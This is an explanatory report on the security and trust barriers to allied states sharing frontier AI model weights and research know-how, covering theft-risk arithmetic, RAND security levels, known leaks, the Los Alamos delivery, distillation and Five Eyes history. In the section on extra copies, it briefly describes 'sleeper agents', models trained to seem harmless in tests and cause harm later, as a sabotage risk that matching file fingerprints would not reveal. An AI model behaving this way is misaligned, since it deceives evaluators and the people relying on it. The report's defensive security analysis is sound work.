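# Security and trust barriers to sharing frontier AI models and research among allied states

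## What would allied governments share, and what stands in the way?

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and companies in the United States and China build almost all of them. Several proposals published since 2024 call for allied governments to build, hold or use these models together, so one state would have to trust another with files and research that hostile intelligence services want. The barriers to that trust include the risk of theft, incompatible staff vetting, weak networks, Chinese suppliers and investors, and doubts about the United States.

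Much of the interest in sharing comes from middle powers, which have substantial AI talent, money or industry but no frontier developer on the scale of the American or Chinese ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) describes a dilemma for these states. If they adopt foreign models, they depend on whoever controls them, and if they hold back, they risk falling behind economically and militarily. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that they can preserve some freedom of action by working together, though none can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help them cooperate.

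### Weights and know-how

A developer's most closely guarded file contains its model's weights. These are the numbers a language model uses in the enormous amount of arithmetic that turns a question into an answer. They start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions as it processes a vast body of text. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a leading training run, which produces these weights, cost about half a billion dollars in 2025.

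Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer. A thief needs suitable chips but no research programme, and can retrain the model for other purposes, including ones that the developer's safeguards would have blocked. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place. Nobody can recall the copy, and the developer cannot cut off access to it because it runs without the developer's servers. A government that lends weights to an ally gets, at best, a promise that the ally has deleted them, whereas it could see whether a lent aircraft had been returned. A stolen copy works as well as the original, though both become outdated as better models appear.

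The other secret is research know-how, the methods developers use to make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Frontier developers mostly keep such methods as trade secrets, which have value only while they stay secret. A patent would give a method legal protection but also make it public.

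Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of staff. Some of the most valuable ideas can also be stated briefly. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that the attention mechanism, the idea at the core of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Researchers who change employers openly take methods with them. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, regards hiring from American laboratories as a partly legal kind of industrial espionage, and recommends it to any middle-power project that wants to catch up. Leicht also expects less know-how to spread this way as the laboratories divide their staff into closed teams.

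A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, whereas stolen know-how helps the thief build later models, and only if the thief has the necessary chips, data and engineers. The allies best able to contribute to a joint project could therefore also gain the most from what they learned there.

### Forms of sharing, from least trust to most

Ordinary paid access requires the least trust. The model stays on the developer's machines, and the customer sends it questions over a network. The customer never receives the weights, but it can train another model on a large number of the answers, a practice known as distillation, which transfers part of the original model's ability. Most of the risk lies with the customer. Its questions may contain state secrets, which the supplying state could copy, and the supplier or its government can restrict or end the service. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and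 Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) objects that Europe's strongest tool for finding flaws in its own software is granted by a private company and licensed by a foreign government, which can revoke it.

Pre-release testing lets a government's experts examine a model before the public has it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected national AI safety institutes to do this work and thought they would need special access to the model and perhaps its weights. Testers learn what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. A leaked test report could guide attackers, so the developer has to trust the institute to keep the results confidential even when it doesn't share the weights. The ally learns about the model but gains no right to use it later. It also has no say in how the developer trains the next one, which Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey consider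 the larger loss.

With a hosted copy, the weights sit in an ally's data centre while the developer or the supplying state keeps control of them. Commercial products already come close. Google sells a version of its cloud that runs on the customer's own premises, and it announced that it would offer its Gemini models there (Sambi, 2026). One variant is air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks, and runs on hardware that Google supplies. Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract to provide this variant to NATO's communications agency for an analysis and training centre. Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato* reports that a similar deal with Britain's Ministry of Defence came several months earlier.

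A better-documented case of a frontier model running on a government's own systems is domestic. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), part of the American nuclear weapons complex, reported that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), quoted by van der Weij, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory and OpenAI answer to the same government and courts, an assurance a developer would not have if it sent model weights to an ally.

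A hosted copy gives the host's technicians physical access to the machines, so the host could realistically steal the model, and a third country could steal it from the host. The supplier can still withhold repairs, updates and the next model, and without them the copy slowly falls behind. An air gap keeps the host's questions private from the supplier, but it also prevents the supplier from seeing what the host does with the model.

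A supplier that hands over a full copy of the weights loses control of that model and can withhold only future ones. Belfield imagines licensed companies or public agencies in each participating country, which would receive the weights, adapt them and offer access at home. Monitors would check that no licensee copied the model further or trained dangerous abilities into it. Belfield compares this to a central plant that ships enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection. The comparison fails in an important way, because inspectors can detect missing uranium by measuring what is left, but copying a file leaves the original intact. The recipient of a full copy can do anything with it that a thief could, and the file could also be stolen from the recipient.

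Joint training with joint ownership needs the most trust, because the partners share know-how as well as weights. Each partner's researchers would learn the methods through their work, without any theft, and a member that left would keep that knowledge. The remaining members may also lose money, chips or staff they had counted on. If the computers are all in one country, that country's government could shut the others out.

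Federated learning seems to ease concerns about sharing data, because it lets computing centres in several countries contribute to one training run while each keeps its own data at home. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion post to the Blueprint, cites a French and British federated learning project as evidence that countries can cooperate without sending sensitive data abroad. But the technique does little to protect the model, because in the usual arrangement every site trains its own copy and the weights end up in more places.

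### Three proposals

Belfield proposes a US-led partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading Western companies. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and receive access in tiers. Belfield considers CERN, the European particle physics laboratory and the usual comparison for joint AI projects, a poor guide because its research has little military use and rival states can take part. The partnership's computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would run their physical, digital and personnel security. The agencies would aim for the upper end of the five-level scale of Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), which runs from protection against amateur attackers (SL1) to protection against the most capable states (SL5).

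Belfield ranks such a project as less secure than a purely American one but more secure than a private company's. The arrangement protects the model from weaknesses in allied networks, but gives the allies much less protection from the US government, which would make the decisions after notifying or consulting them. An ally that disagreed could object or leave, and Belfield considers the threat of leaving real leverage because allies hold much of the chip supply chain.

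The Blueprint, which has 29 authors and a lead drafter at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from the opposite concern, that middle powers depend on both the United States and China. It proposes that they train their own frontier models through a partnership that has a few core facilities, shares costs and draws lessons from CERN and Airbus. It says little about security beyond recommending that terms of participation take national security risks into account, that agreements protect existing intellectual property, and that partners avoid relying on computers in non-member states or under foreign ownership. It does not explain who would vet the staff or guard the model weights, and it leaves open whether members would license the model, access it through a central body or release it to everyone.

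This is a serious gap by the Blueprint's own reasoning. Abecassis and colleagues report that the most advanced closed models have already crossed risk thresholds that call for strong protection of their weights, and they expect security agencies to oppose the open release of anything comparable. A successful partnership would own such a model. They also count it as an advantage that members with differing interests would find it hard to withhold the technology from others, though this would be a weakness for anyone trying to keep the weights secret.

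Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* in June 2026, just after the American government had used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. The essay estimates that a middle-power frontier developer would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. The likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia, with a standing invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. Leicht says little about protection against spies beyond asking for the full support of the members' national security authorities, and is far more concerned about whether the coalition would stay together. Leicht expects American pressure to extend to trade and security cooperation, and Washington to approach members one at a time with offers of data centres and exemptions from export controls.

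Leicht gives Britain as an example of a government that might accept, because it seems the most likely to meet American standards on security and alignment. The qualities that would make Britain a safe partner for the coalition would therefore also make it the easiest to lure away. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. Leicht suggests that members commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in a form that a defector could not take back. That would help with money and machines, but no contract can stop a defector from taking its know-how with it. Leicht says the whole scheme can be read either as a plan or as a demonstration that it will never happen, and leans towards the second reading.

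### The rules governments already use

Rules that states already use to exchange secrets, including security clearances and need to know, would shape any exchange of models. A security clearance is a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. The vetting can cover finances, drug use, sexual life and relatives in hostile states. Under the need-to-know rule, a person with clearance may see information only if their task requires it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their advice about know-how on a strict version of this rule, in which as few people as possible have the complete picture.

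Originator control lets whoever produced a piece of information decide who else may receive it. The originator of a single agency's report is obvious, but if six countries trained a model together, or an ally adapted one with its own data, the partners would have to agree in advance on who counts as the originator. An information security agreement sets out how two states protect the classified information they choose to exchange, but it does not oblige either state to share any.

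### The order of the obstacles

Theft is the first obstacle, because every additional site that holds a model's weights gives attackers another target. Governments might respond by sharing only within Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But the partnership developed its practices for intelligence reports, and they may not suit a model that thousands of people use. Members of a wider group would have to accept one another's security clearances and trust the networks of members with weak defences, a long-standing worry about Japan. Their pacts would also have to survive political disputes like the one that nearly ended a pact between Japan and South Korea in 2019.

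Vetting strict enough to stop spies could drive away the researchers a joint project depends on. Chinese equipment, models and investment could also give outsiders access to the project, and the dispute over Huawei's role in 5G networks showed how hard it is for allies to agree on such risks. The last obstacle is that the United States supplies most of the models and chips its allies want and can stop supplying them.

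## Do more copies of the weights mean more risk of theft?

How much an extra copy of a model's weights raises the risk of theft depends on how well the new holder protects it and how well existing holders protect theirs.

### A simple model of the risk

Suppose that several organisations each hold a copy, and let p be the chance that a given holder loses its copy to a thief within a year. That holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p. If the holders' fortunes are independent, the chance that all of them get through safely is the product of these terms, and the chance of at least one theft is the remainder:

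P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The first theft matters most, because a thief with one copy can make as many more as it likes. Nobody knows the true values of p, so the percentages below are only illustrative.

| Holders | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One holder at 2% | 2.0% |
| Five holders at 2% each | 9.6% |
| Four holders at 2% each and one at 10% | 17.0% |
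| A developer at 5%, alone | 5.0% |
| A developer at 5% and four governments at 0.5% each | 6.9% |
| A developer at 1% and four governments at 2% each | 8.7% |

When each holder's chance of a loss is small, the chance of at least one loss is close to the sum of the individual chances, so five holders at 2% each have a combined risk of just under 10%. If one of the five is careless and has a 10% chance of a loss, the total nearly doubles, and that partner accounts for more than half of it.

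Extra copies matter much less when the developer is the weak point. Sharing with four careful governments raises the risk of theft from 5% to 6.9%, so a ban on sharing would lower it by less than two percentage points. In the last row, the governments are the weak point. If a developer that had cut its own risk to 1% shared the weights with four governments at 2% each, the risk would rise almost ninefold. As developers protect their weights better, allies' copies account for a larger share of the risk, unless the allies improve at the same pace.

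### Where the model is too simple

The formula applies only if the holders' failures are unrelated. Allies would probably run the same model on similar chips with much the same software, so one flaw could expose all of them. If each holder's own risk stays the same, this overlap lowers the chance of at least one theft. Suppose that each of the five holders faces a 1% chance of theft through a flaw they all share and another 1% through weaknesses of its own. Each still has roughly a 2% chance of a loss, but the chance of at least one theft falls from 9.6% to 5.9%, because some of the thefts now happen together. If the holders always failed together, it would be 2%, the same as for a single holder. But shared software also gives attackers a stronger reason to look for flaws, since one discovery would work against five targets, and their extra effort raises every holder's p.

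Attackers also choose their targets, whereas the formula gives each holder a fixed p. An intelligence service can compare the sites and work on the easiest. In the group with four holders at 2% and one at 10%, the service might ignore the four and concentrate on the fifth. If the extra effort doubles its chance there, the total risk rises from 17% to 20%, and no amount of spending on the four strong sites would reduce it. The same reasoning favours sharing when the new host is more secure than the developer, because a sensible attacker would leave the host alone.

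It is also hard to say what counts as one copy, because a data centre with many users loads the weights onto many machines and keeps backups. Lisa Thiergart said in a talk called *Security* that developers' weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though Thiergart expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. A foreign host brings its own administrators, repair staff and backups, and somebody has to deliver each new version. Any of these people could be a spy. Nevo and colleagues advise developers to gather all copies onto a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. A developer that gave copies to four governments would increase both the number of systems and the number of people with access, even if each government followed the advice at home.

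### What extra copies protect against

A country can also lose a model through a fire, an attack on its data centre or a supplier's decision to cut it off. Extra copies reduce this risk, because the country loses the model only if every copy fails. If each site has an independent 5% chance of going out of action in a given year, the chance that all of them do is 0.25% with two sites and about 0.01% with three.

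Here, assuming that sites fail independently makes the result look too good, because a shared flaw could disable every site at once. In the extreme case of a cut-off, a single decision can stop every copy, however many there are, if they all need a licence that one company renews or a permit from one government.

Extra copies are also a poor defence against tampering with the model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, warns that China could sabotage American models during training. It mentions "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to seem harmless in tests and cause harm later. Partners could detect a change to one copy by comparing short digital fingerprints computed from their files. But if the sabotage happened before anyone made the copies, every copy would contain it and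 the fingerprints would match.

The other argument for a joint project is that partners can pool their security budgets. If five governments each built a model alone, each would have to guard its own set of weights with its own money. If they instead paid together for two sites with a 1% risk of theft each, the formula gives a total risk of 2.0%, compared with 9.6% for five sites at 2% each, and the second site would still serve as a backup in most accidents. But three of the five governments would have no copy on their own soil and would rely on the other two, although they had wanted to stop relying on other countries for this technology.

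Spending on security also takes time to have an effect. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. Partners that agreed to share a model next year would have to use mostly the buildings and networks they have now.

### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for judging this kind of security comes from Nevo and colleagues' 2024 report for RAND. The report identifies 38 routes of attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could use each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report sorts attackers by the resources they can put into one operation, and each security level corresponds to the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

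| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
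| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

A single value of p can mislead because p depends on who wants the weights and how badly. A site at SL3 might be almost safe from criminals but nearly defenceless against a state that had made stealing the weights a priority. Attackers' interest, and therefore p, can change suddenly when a developer announces a better model.

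The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, describes SL5 as protection that could plausibly defeat attackers whose expertise is years ahead of published research. Nevo and colleagues thought reaching this level would take years of investment and help from national security agencies. Their priorities include completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and special hardware that lets people use a model but not extract it.

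These measures get harder to implement with every added site. Developers would have to carry each update into every isolated network, and every host would need its own version of the special hardware. Isolation also slows ordinary research, which is presumably why the SL5 standard aims to keep developers productive as well.

Attackers are improving too. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level and warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. A defence that stops a criminal group this year may not stop it next year, so if an agreement fixed one security standard for ten years, that standard would probably become too weak long before the agreement expired.

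Research know-how needs a separate scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed one in July 2026, with five levels and 44 routes of attack. To apply to know-how, the formula would have to count the people who understand a method as well as the places that store a file.

### How well developers protect their weights

Thiergart noted that developers' actual security levels are not public. Several developers do publish frameworks that promise stronger protection as their models become more capable. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found that these frameworks differ in how they measure a model's abilities, at what point they require more security, and which controls they then apply. An ally that wanted to match "the developer's standard" would therefore have to choose which developer's framework to follow.

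The study cites two steps that developers took in 2025. Anthropic activated stronger protections when it could not rule out that its newest Claude model might help someone develop biological weapons. Google tightened security after deciding that a version of Gemini was approaching the point where it could help users carry out damaging cyberattacks.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic's May 2025 announcement, said that the new security controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That roughly corresponds to SL3 and leaves out the intelligence services that worry governments most. One of the controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the file is so large, this limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to copy out.

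Mitch and colleagues doubt that market pressure alone will produce security good enough to stop theft by states. A developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that spend less, and its published commitments are not binding. But the leading developers are rich and technically skilled, and they want to protect their property. Mitch and colleagues also accept that strict rules could slow these developers down while Chinese rivals face no similar rules. Of the four approaches they compare, they rate binding government standards highest for security and self-regulation lowest.

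Arnold is much harsher, citing an April 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI to argue that the leading American laboratories have serious weaknesses at every stage of development. The article calls for much stricter government control, and the claim rests largely on one company's account of what it saw. But The Cipher Brief also reports that some experts think today's commercial security products can't defend internet-connected systems against states.

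So the developer may well be the weak point against a determined state, which supports the argument that a few extra copies add little risk. But the argument also assumes that the governments would be much more secure than the developer, which is harder to accept. The Cipher Brief lists the US State Department among the recent victims of Chinese intruders, and some allied networks, including Japan's, have had serious breaches. A theft risk of 0.5% a year might be realistic for a nuclear weapons laboratory, but it looks optimistic for an ordinary ministry.

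A common standard would at least let each side check the other. The Cipher Brief mentions an earlier American export control proposal that would have required companies to secure models they stored or trained abroad. Under such a rule, an ally that wanted to host a model would have to bring its data centre up to the required security level before receiving a copy.

### Thefts and leaks on the public record

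There is no confirmed public case of a state or criminal group stealing a frontier model's weights. The Cipher Brief describes two related incidents, both concerning know-how. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how its AI systems were designed, and in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Arnold, without identifying a specific theft, says that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to model weights.

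The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that developers' defences work. A theft can go unnoticed, and a company that discovered one would have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

Some less closely guarded weights have leaked, and the best-known leaks came from copies that developers had given to other people. Meta began supplying its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the files were on a public message board about a week later. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's older models. Neither developer was treating the file as a state secret, so these leaks are weak evidence of how well a government would protect a hosted copy. They do show that a developer's own security does not protect a copy held by a careless recipient.

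### The delivery to Los Alamos

The way OpenAI's o3 was installed on the Venado supercomputer shows what a more careful transfer involves. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI planned to work with Microsoft to put o1 or a later model in the same series on the machine. Researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would advise on safety.

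The weights arrived in May 2025, in the locked briefcases that Keating described. Los Alamos National Laboratory's announcement does not mention how they travelled. Scientists first used the model for general research. Venado later moved to the classified network, which allowed them to use the model for weapons work but cut off some other research projects.

Carrying the weights by hand meant nobody could intercept them on the internet, and a few people could keep the drives in sight for the whole journey. Once the model was installed at Los Alamos, its security depended on guards, a closed network and vetted staff, all of which the laboratory already had because it works on nuclear weapons. Few of the data centres an ally might offer would have comparable protection, and building it would cost far more than the delivery.

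Hand delivery also makes it harder to stay up to date. Los Alamos announced on 28 August 2025 that Venado was running OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. An ally on another continent would need a new delivery for each new model, and each delivery is another chance for something to go wrong.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Stolen weights lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally good model for free. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity.

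*The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes a similar informal judgement from Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI. In July, Ball thought the earlier Kimi K3 was about as good at coding as the best public models from the first quarter of the year.

A model that is valuable for only a few months is less likely to be stolen while it is still valuable. If five holders each face a 2% yearly chance of theft, as before, and the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of a theft is about 2.5% in the first three months after they receive a model, 5.7% in the first seven months, and 9.6% over the whole year. But partners that installed every new model immediately would always hold a valuable one, so their yearly risk would stay at 9.6%. They could reduce it by accepting only models that were several months old, although these would be less worth having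 because partners could by then download something similar without needing anyone's permission.

Stolen weights could stay useful for longer than these gaps suggest. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, which governments care a great deal about. A thief who took a model before its release could also gain the months when the developer was still testing it. The Cipher Brief describes unreleased models as the real prize, partly because they could help Chinese developers build their next generation of models. A joint project that trained its own models would have unreleased weights on its machines most of the time, whereas a country hosting a copy of a commercial product might never receive any.

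The gap also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights. Ball was surprised that the Chinese state still allowed this, given the risks. If Beijing stopped it, the free alternatives would fall further behind and a stolen American model would stay valuable for longer. Even a lead of a few months can matter, because defenders can use a model that is good at finding software flaws to repair their own systems first. They lose that head start if an attacker steals the model on the day they receive it.

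### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, does not require access to the weights. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original, and whoever trains it still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has openly used distillation on its own models, passing reasoning abilities from R1 to smaller ones. The Cipher Brief notes claims that DeepSeek also trained its V3 model on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Observers can easily overestimate how much Chinese progress comes from copying other companies' models this way. Ball, who works for one of the companies with the most reason to complain about distillation, did not think it could explain how good Kimi K3 was.

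The risk that someone will use a model's answers to train another model depends on how many people can query it and how much they can ask, and has little to do with the number of copies of the weights. A developer that keeps a single copy perfectly secure still runs this risk once it sells access to the public, so refusing to give copies to allies would not remove it. The developer can limit the number of queries, check who its customers are, and look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data.

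Hosting a copy with an ally raises the risk of leaks through the model's answers in one way and lowers it in another. If the copy is behind an air gap, only the host can check whether someone is collecting answers in bulk. But only people the host has approved can use it, and they are far fewer than the customers of a public service. An ally's classified copy could well leak less through its answers than the commercial version of the same model does.

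Theft makes distillation easier. Someone who has the weights can query the model without limit and see the probability it assigned to each possible next word, which is better training material than the answers alone. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese companies could distill stolen unreleased models into smaller, cheaper ones. These would need fewer advanced chips, so the theft would also weaken the American export controls that keep such chips scarce in China.

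## How does Five Eyes sharing work, and would it work for AI models?

Five Eyes grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War and still deals mainly in signals intelligence, which is information from intercepted communications. The BBC's *Diary reveals birth of secret UK-US spy pact* describes how four American codebreakers visited Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, in February 1941, ten months before the United States entered the war. The British told the visitors that they had broken Germany's Enigma code, and the Americans revealed that they had broken Purple, a Japanese code.

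The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals intelligence agency, and GCHQ is its British counterpart. During the Second World War, the American army and navy each built up their own exchanges with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. On 5 March 1946, British and American officials signed a peacetime agreement, later called UKUSA.

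Of the other three members, Canada joined in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). *The Phantom Eye* (Battersby and Ball, 2023) cites an argument that Canada and Australia gained entry with the help of the Soviet defectors Igor Gouzenko and Vladimir Petrov. New Zealand had less to offer and set up a small military signals unit to qualify. Battersby and Ball doubt that New Zealand could collect anything in 1956 that the other four could not.

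### What the members promised one another

The NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) is a draft of the main agreement that negotiators approved on 1 November 1945. Under this draft, each side would give the other all the results of its work on foreign communications, from raw intercepts to translated messages. It could withhold a category of results only if the other side agreed. The rule for codebreaking methods was looser. Either side could withhold a method when its special interests required, but it had to notify the other and describe the method well enough to convey its importance.

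The NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), a set of appendices from February 1946, contains the details. Each side had to supply its intelligence routinely and without request, which matters because nobody can ask for a report without knowing that it exists. Neither side had to reveal where its raw intercepts came from. Each had to explain its codebreaking machines and other tools fully, but if asked for copies, it only had to try to supply them, as a gift, loan, sale or rental.

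The two countries also divided the work. Each chose its own targets and kept the other informed of what it was working on and roughly how many people it had assigned. They then removed unwanted duplication by agreement. Each posted a senior liaison officer to the other, and liaison officers normally had unrestricted access to the offices that produced the intelligence.

Both sides followed the same handling rules. Decoded messages carried the code word CREAM and were top secret. Intelligence from studying the pattern of communications, without reading them, carried the code word IVORY and was classified one level lower. Only people who needed the material for their work could see it, and most of them first had to pass a special security check. Each side kept a full list of these people and told the other which departments they worked in and roughly how many there were. They had to keep the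 material secret permanently, even if a newspaper published it.

Neither side could deal with a third country on signals intelligence without the other's consent, and each had to share the results of any such dealings with the other. The NSA draft treated the Dominions, which were self-governing members of the British Commonwealth, as neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. Either side could end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

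A separate British-American agreement from 1961 covers classified information in general. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes the agreement's version of originator control. The recipient may not pass information to a third government without the supplier's approval, may use it only for the stated purpose, and must protect it about as well as the supplier does. The recipient must also respect any patents, copyrights or trade secrets.

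### Why it has lasted

Either side can leave the treaty at will, so the partnership must have lasted 80 years because of how the agencies work. Kim and Perlin (2019), in *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance*, describe internal NSA papers that they helped to obtain through a lawsuit. A 1985 review found that the treaty's main text had hardly changed since 1946 because it was so general. The agencies had added appendices as their work changed, and had settled much of the division of labour through personal contact, without a written agreement.

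By 1993 the NSA shared so much with Britain that its managers decided a full list would take too many hours to compile, and asked staff to list what they did not share instead. Somebody had to justify each refusal to share, whereas in most partnerships between governments somebody has to justify each release of a secret.

The members also came to depend on one another. According to the BBC, a GCHQ station in Scarborough, England, supplied important intelligence to President Kennedy during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The 1985 review noted that GCHQ had direct access to NSA computer systems, and a 1997 briefing for President Clinton mentioned British facilities or activities (the exact word is redacted) that existed solely to carry out NSA tasks. Ending such an arrangement would leave both sides with gaps they could not fill quickly.

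New Zealand's history suggests that a member can become useful after it joins. Its most valuable listening station, at Waihopai, opened in 1989, more than 30 years after the country entered the group. Battersby and Ball conclude that New Zealand's value probably grew because it was already a member. They also describe Five Eyes more as an arrangement between intelligence organisations than as an alliance between nations, which helps explain how it has survived quarrels between governments. David Lange, New Zealand's prime minister from 1984, later complained that ministers had known very little about the network their country belonged to.

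This closeness worried some of the people who managed it. Kim and Perlin quote an undated paper by an NSA liaison officer about "integrees", employees of one agency who work inside the other under its direction. The officer complained that some British integrees had begun to lobby for GCHQ. The NSA once refused an integree a post because it would have revealed operations that the United States did not share. Exchanging staff made it harder for even the closest partners to keep secrets from each other.

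### New Zealand's partial exclusion

New Zealand's Labour government barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports after winning the 1984 election. In February 1985, after it refused a visit by an American destroyer, the United States greatly reduced defence and intelligence cooperation, according to a reference article from EBSCO, a library database company. In 2005, AFP reported that the United States was still withholding both, with exceptions such as preparations for deployments to Afghanistan. The American defence secretary later announced during a visit that cooperation would resume (NAPSNet Policy Forum, *Nuclear-free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling*, 2012).

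But New Zealand never left Five Eyes. Its signals intelligence agency kept working in the network throughout the dispute, according to *Nuclear-free New Zealand*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia. Battersby and Ball cite an account that the NSA paid to build Waihopai, which opened in the middle of the freeze. The two governments seem to have punished each other in public while their agencies continued the parts of the work that both needed.

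In their 1985 dispute, the United States could reduce New Zealand's access to intelligence by degrees because intelligence arrives continuously and old reports lose value once new ones stop coming. In a similar dispute over a shared AI model, an ally that already held a full copy of the weights would still have it, and the United States could withhold only later versions.

### One insider, several countries' secrets

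Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold secrets to Russia from 2007 until Canadian police arrested him in January 2012. He worked at an intelligence centre in Halifax with access to a computer network that carried allied as well as Canadian reports, and he took material out on a memory stick. Russia was therefore able to get intelligence from other Five Eyes members by recruiting one person in one of the smaller ones. A court sentenced Delisle to 20 years in prison in 2013.

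A few months after that sentence, Edward Snowden, a contractor working for the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents, many of which described GCHQ's work. Others revealed that Australia had tried to listen to the Indonesian president's phone calls, and Indonesia responded by recalling its ambassador and suspending some cooperation with Australia. Australia was therefore harmed by a failure of American security at a site it had no power to inspect. American secrets have also leaked through allies. In 2003 Katharine Gun, who worked at GCHQ, revealed an NSA plan to spy on members of the United Nations before the Iraq War.

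Each person with access adds to the risk that all partners share, as each extra copy of the weights does, and every partner bears the risk from people it did not vet. Five Eyes survived because even a huge leak of documents exposes only part of what its members can do, and they could change their methods and collect new intelligence. An insider who copied a model's weights would take everything the model can do in one theft, unless someone noticed such a large file being copied.

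Sharing can also spread mistakes. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar. Canada gave the United States inaccurate intelligence about him, and American officials detained him and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. Partners that relied on one country's test of an AI model would likewise inherit any error in the test.

### What the five do on AI now

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cybersecurity agencies jointly warned about frontier AI. *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they expected models capable of serious cyber harm to be publicly available within months. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they advised organisations to reduce the number of systems attackers can reach, install security updates faster, deal with outdated systems,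 tighten access controls, and rehearse their response to a breach.

Most of the warning's advice is familiar, but the deadline is shorter. The warning shows that the five countries can agree on how serious a threat is and publish a joint assessment. But it didn't involve sharing models, and any country could read it.

A more revealing case became public in December. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). Constantin (2026) summarises a report by the news site Axios that private talks with the NSA had begun in the summer. The companies told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power,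 and the administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the work.

The public first heard of this on 2 December, when three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA also urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption. These new methods should withstand attack by quantum computers, and the weaknesses do not affect them.

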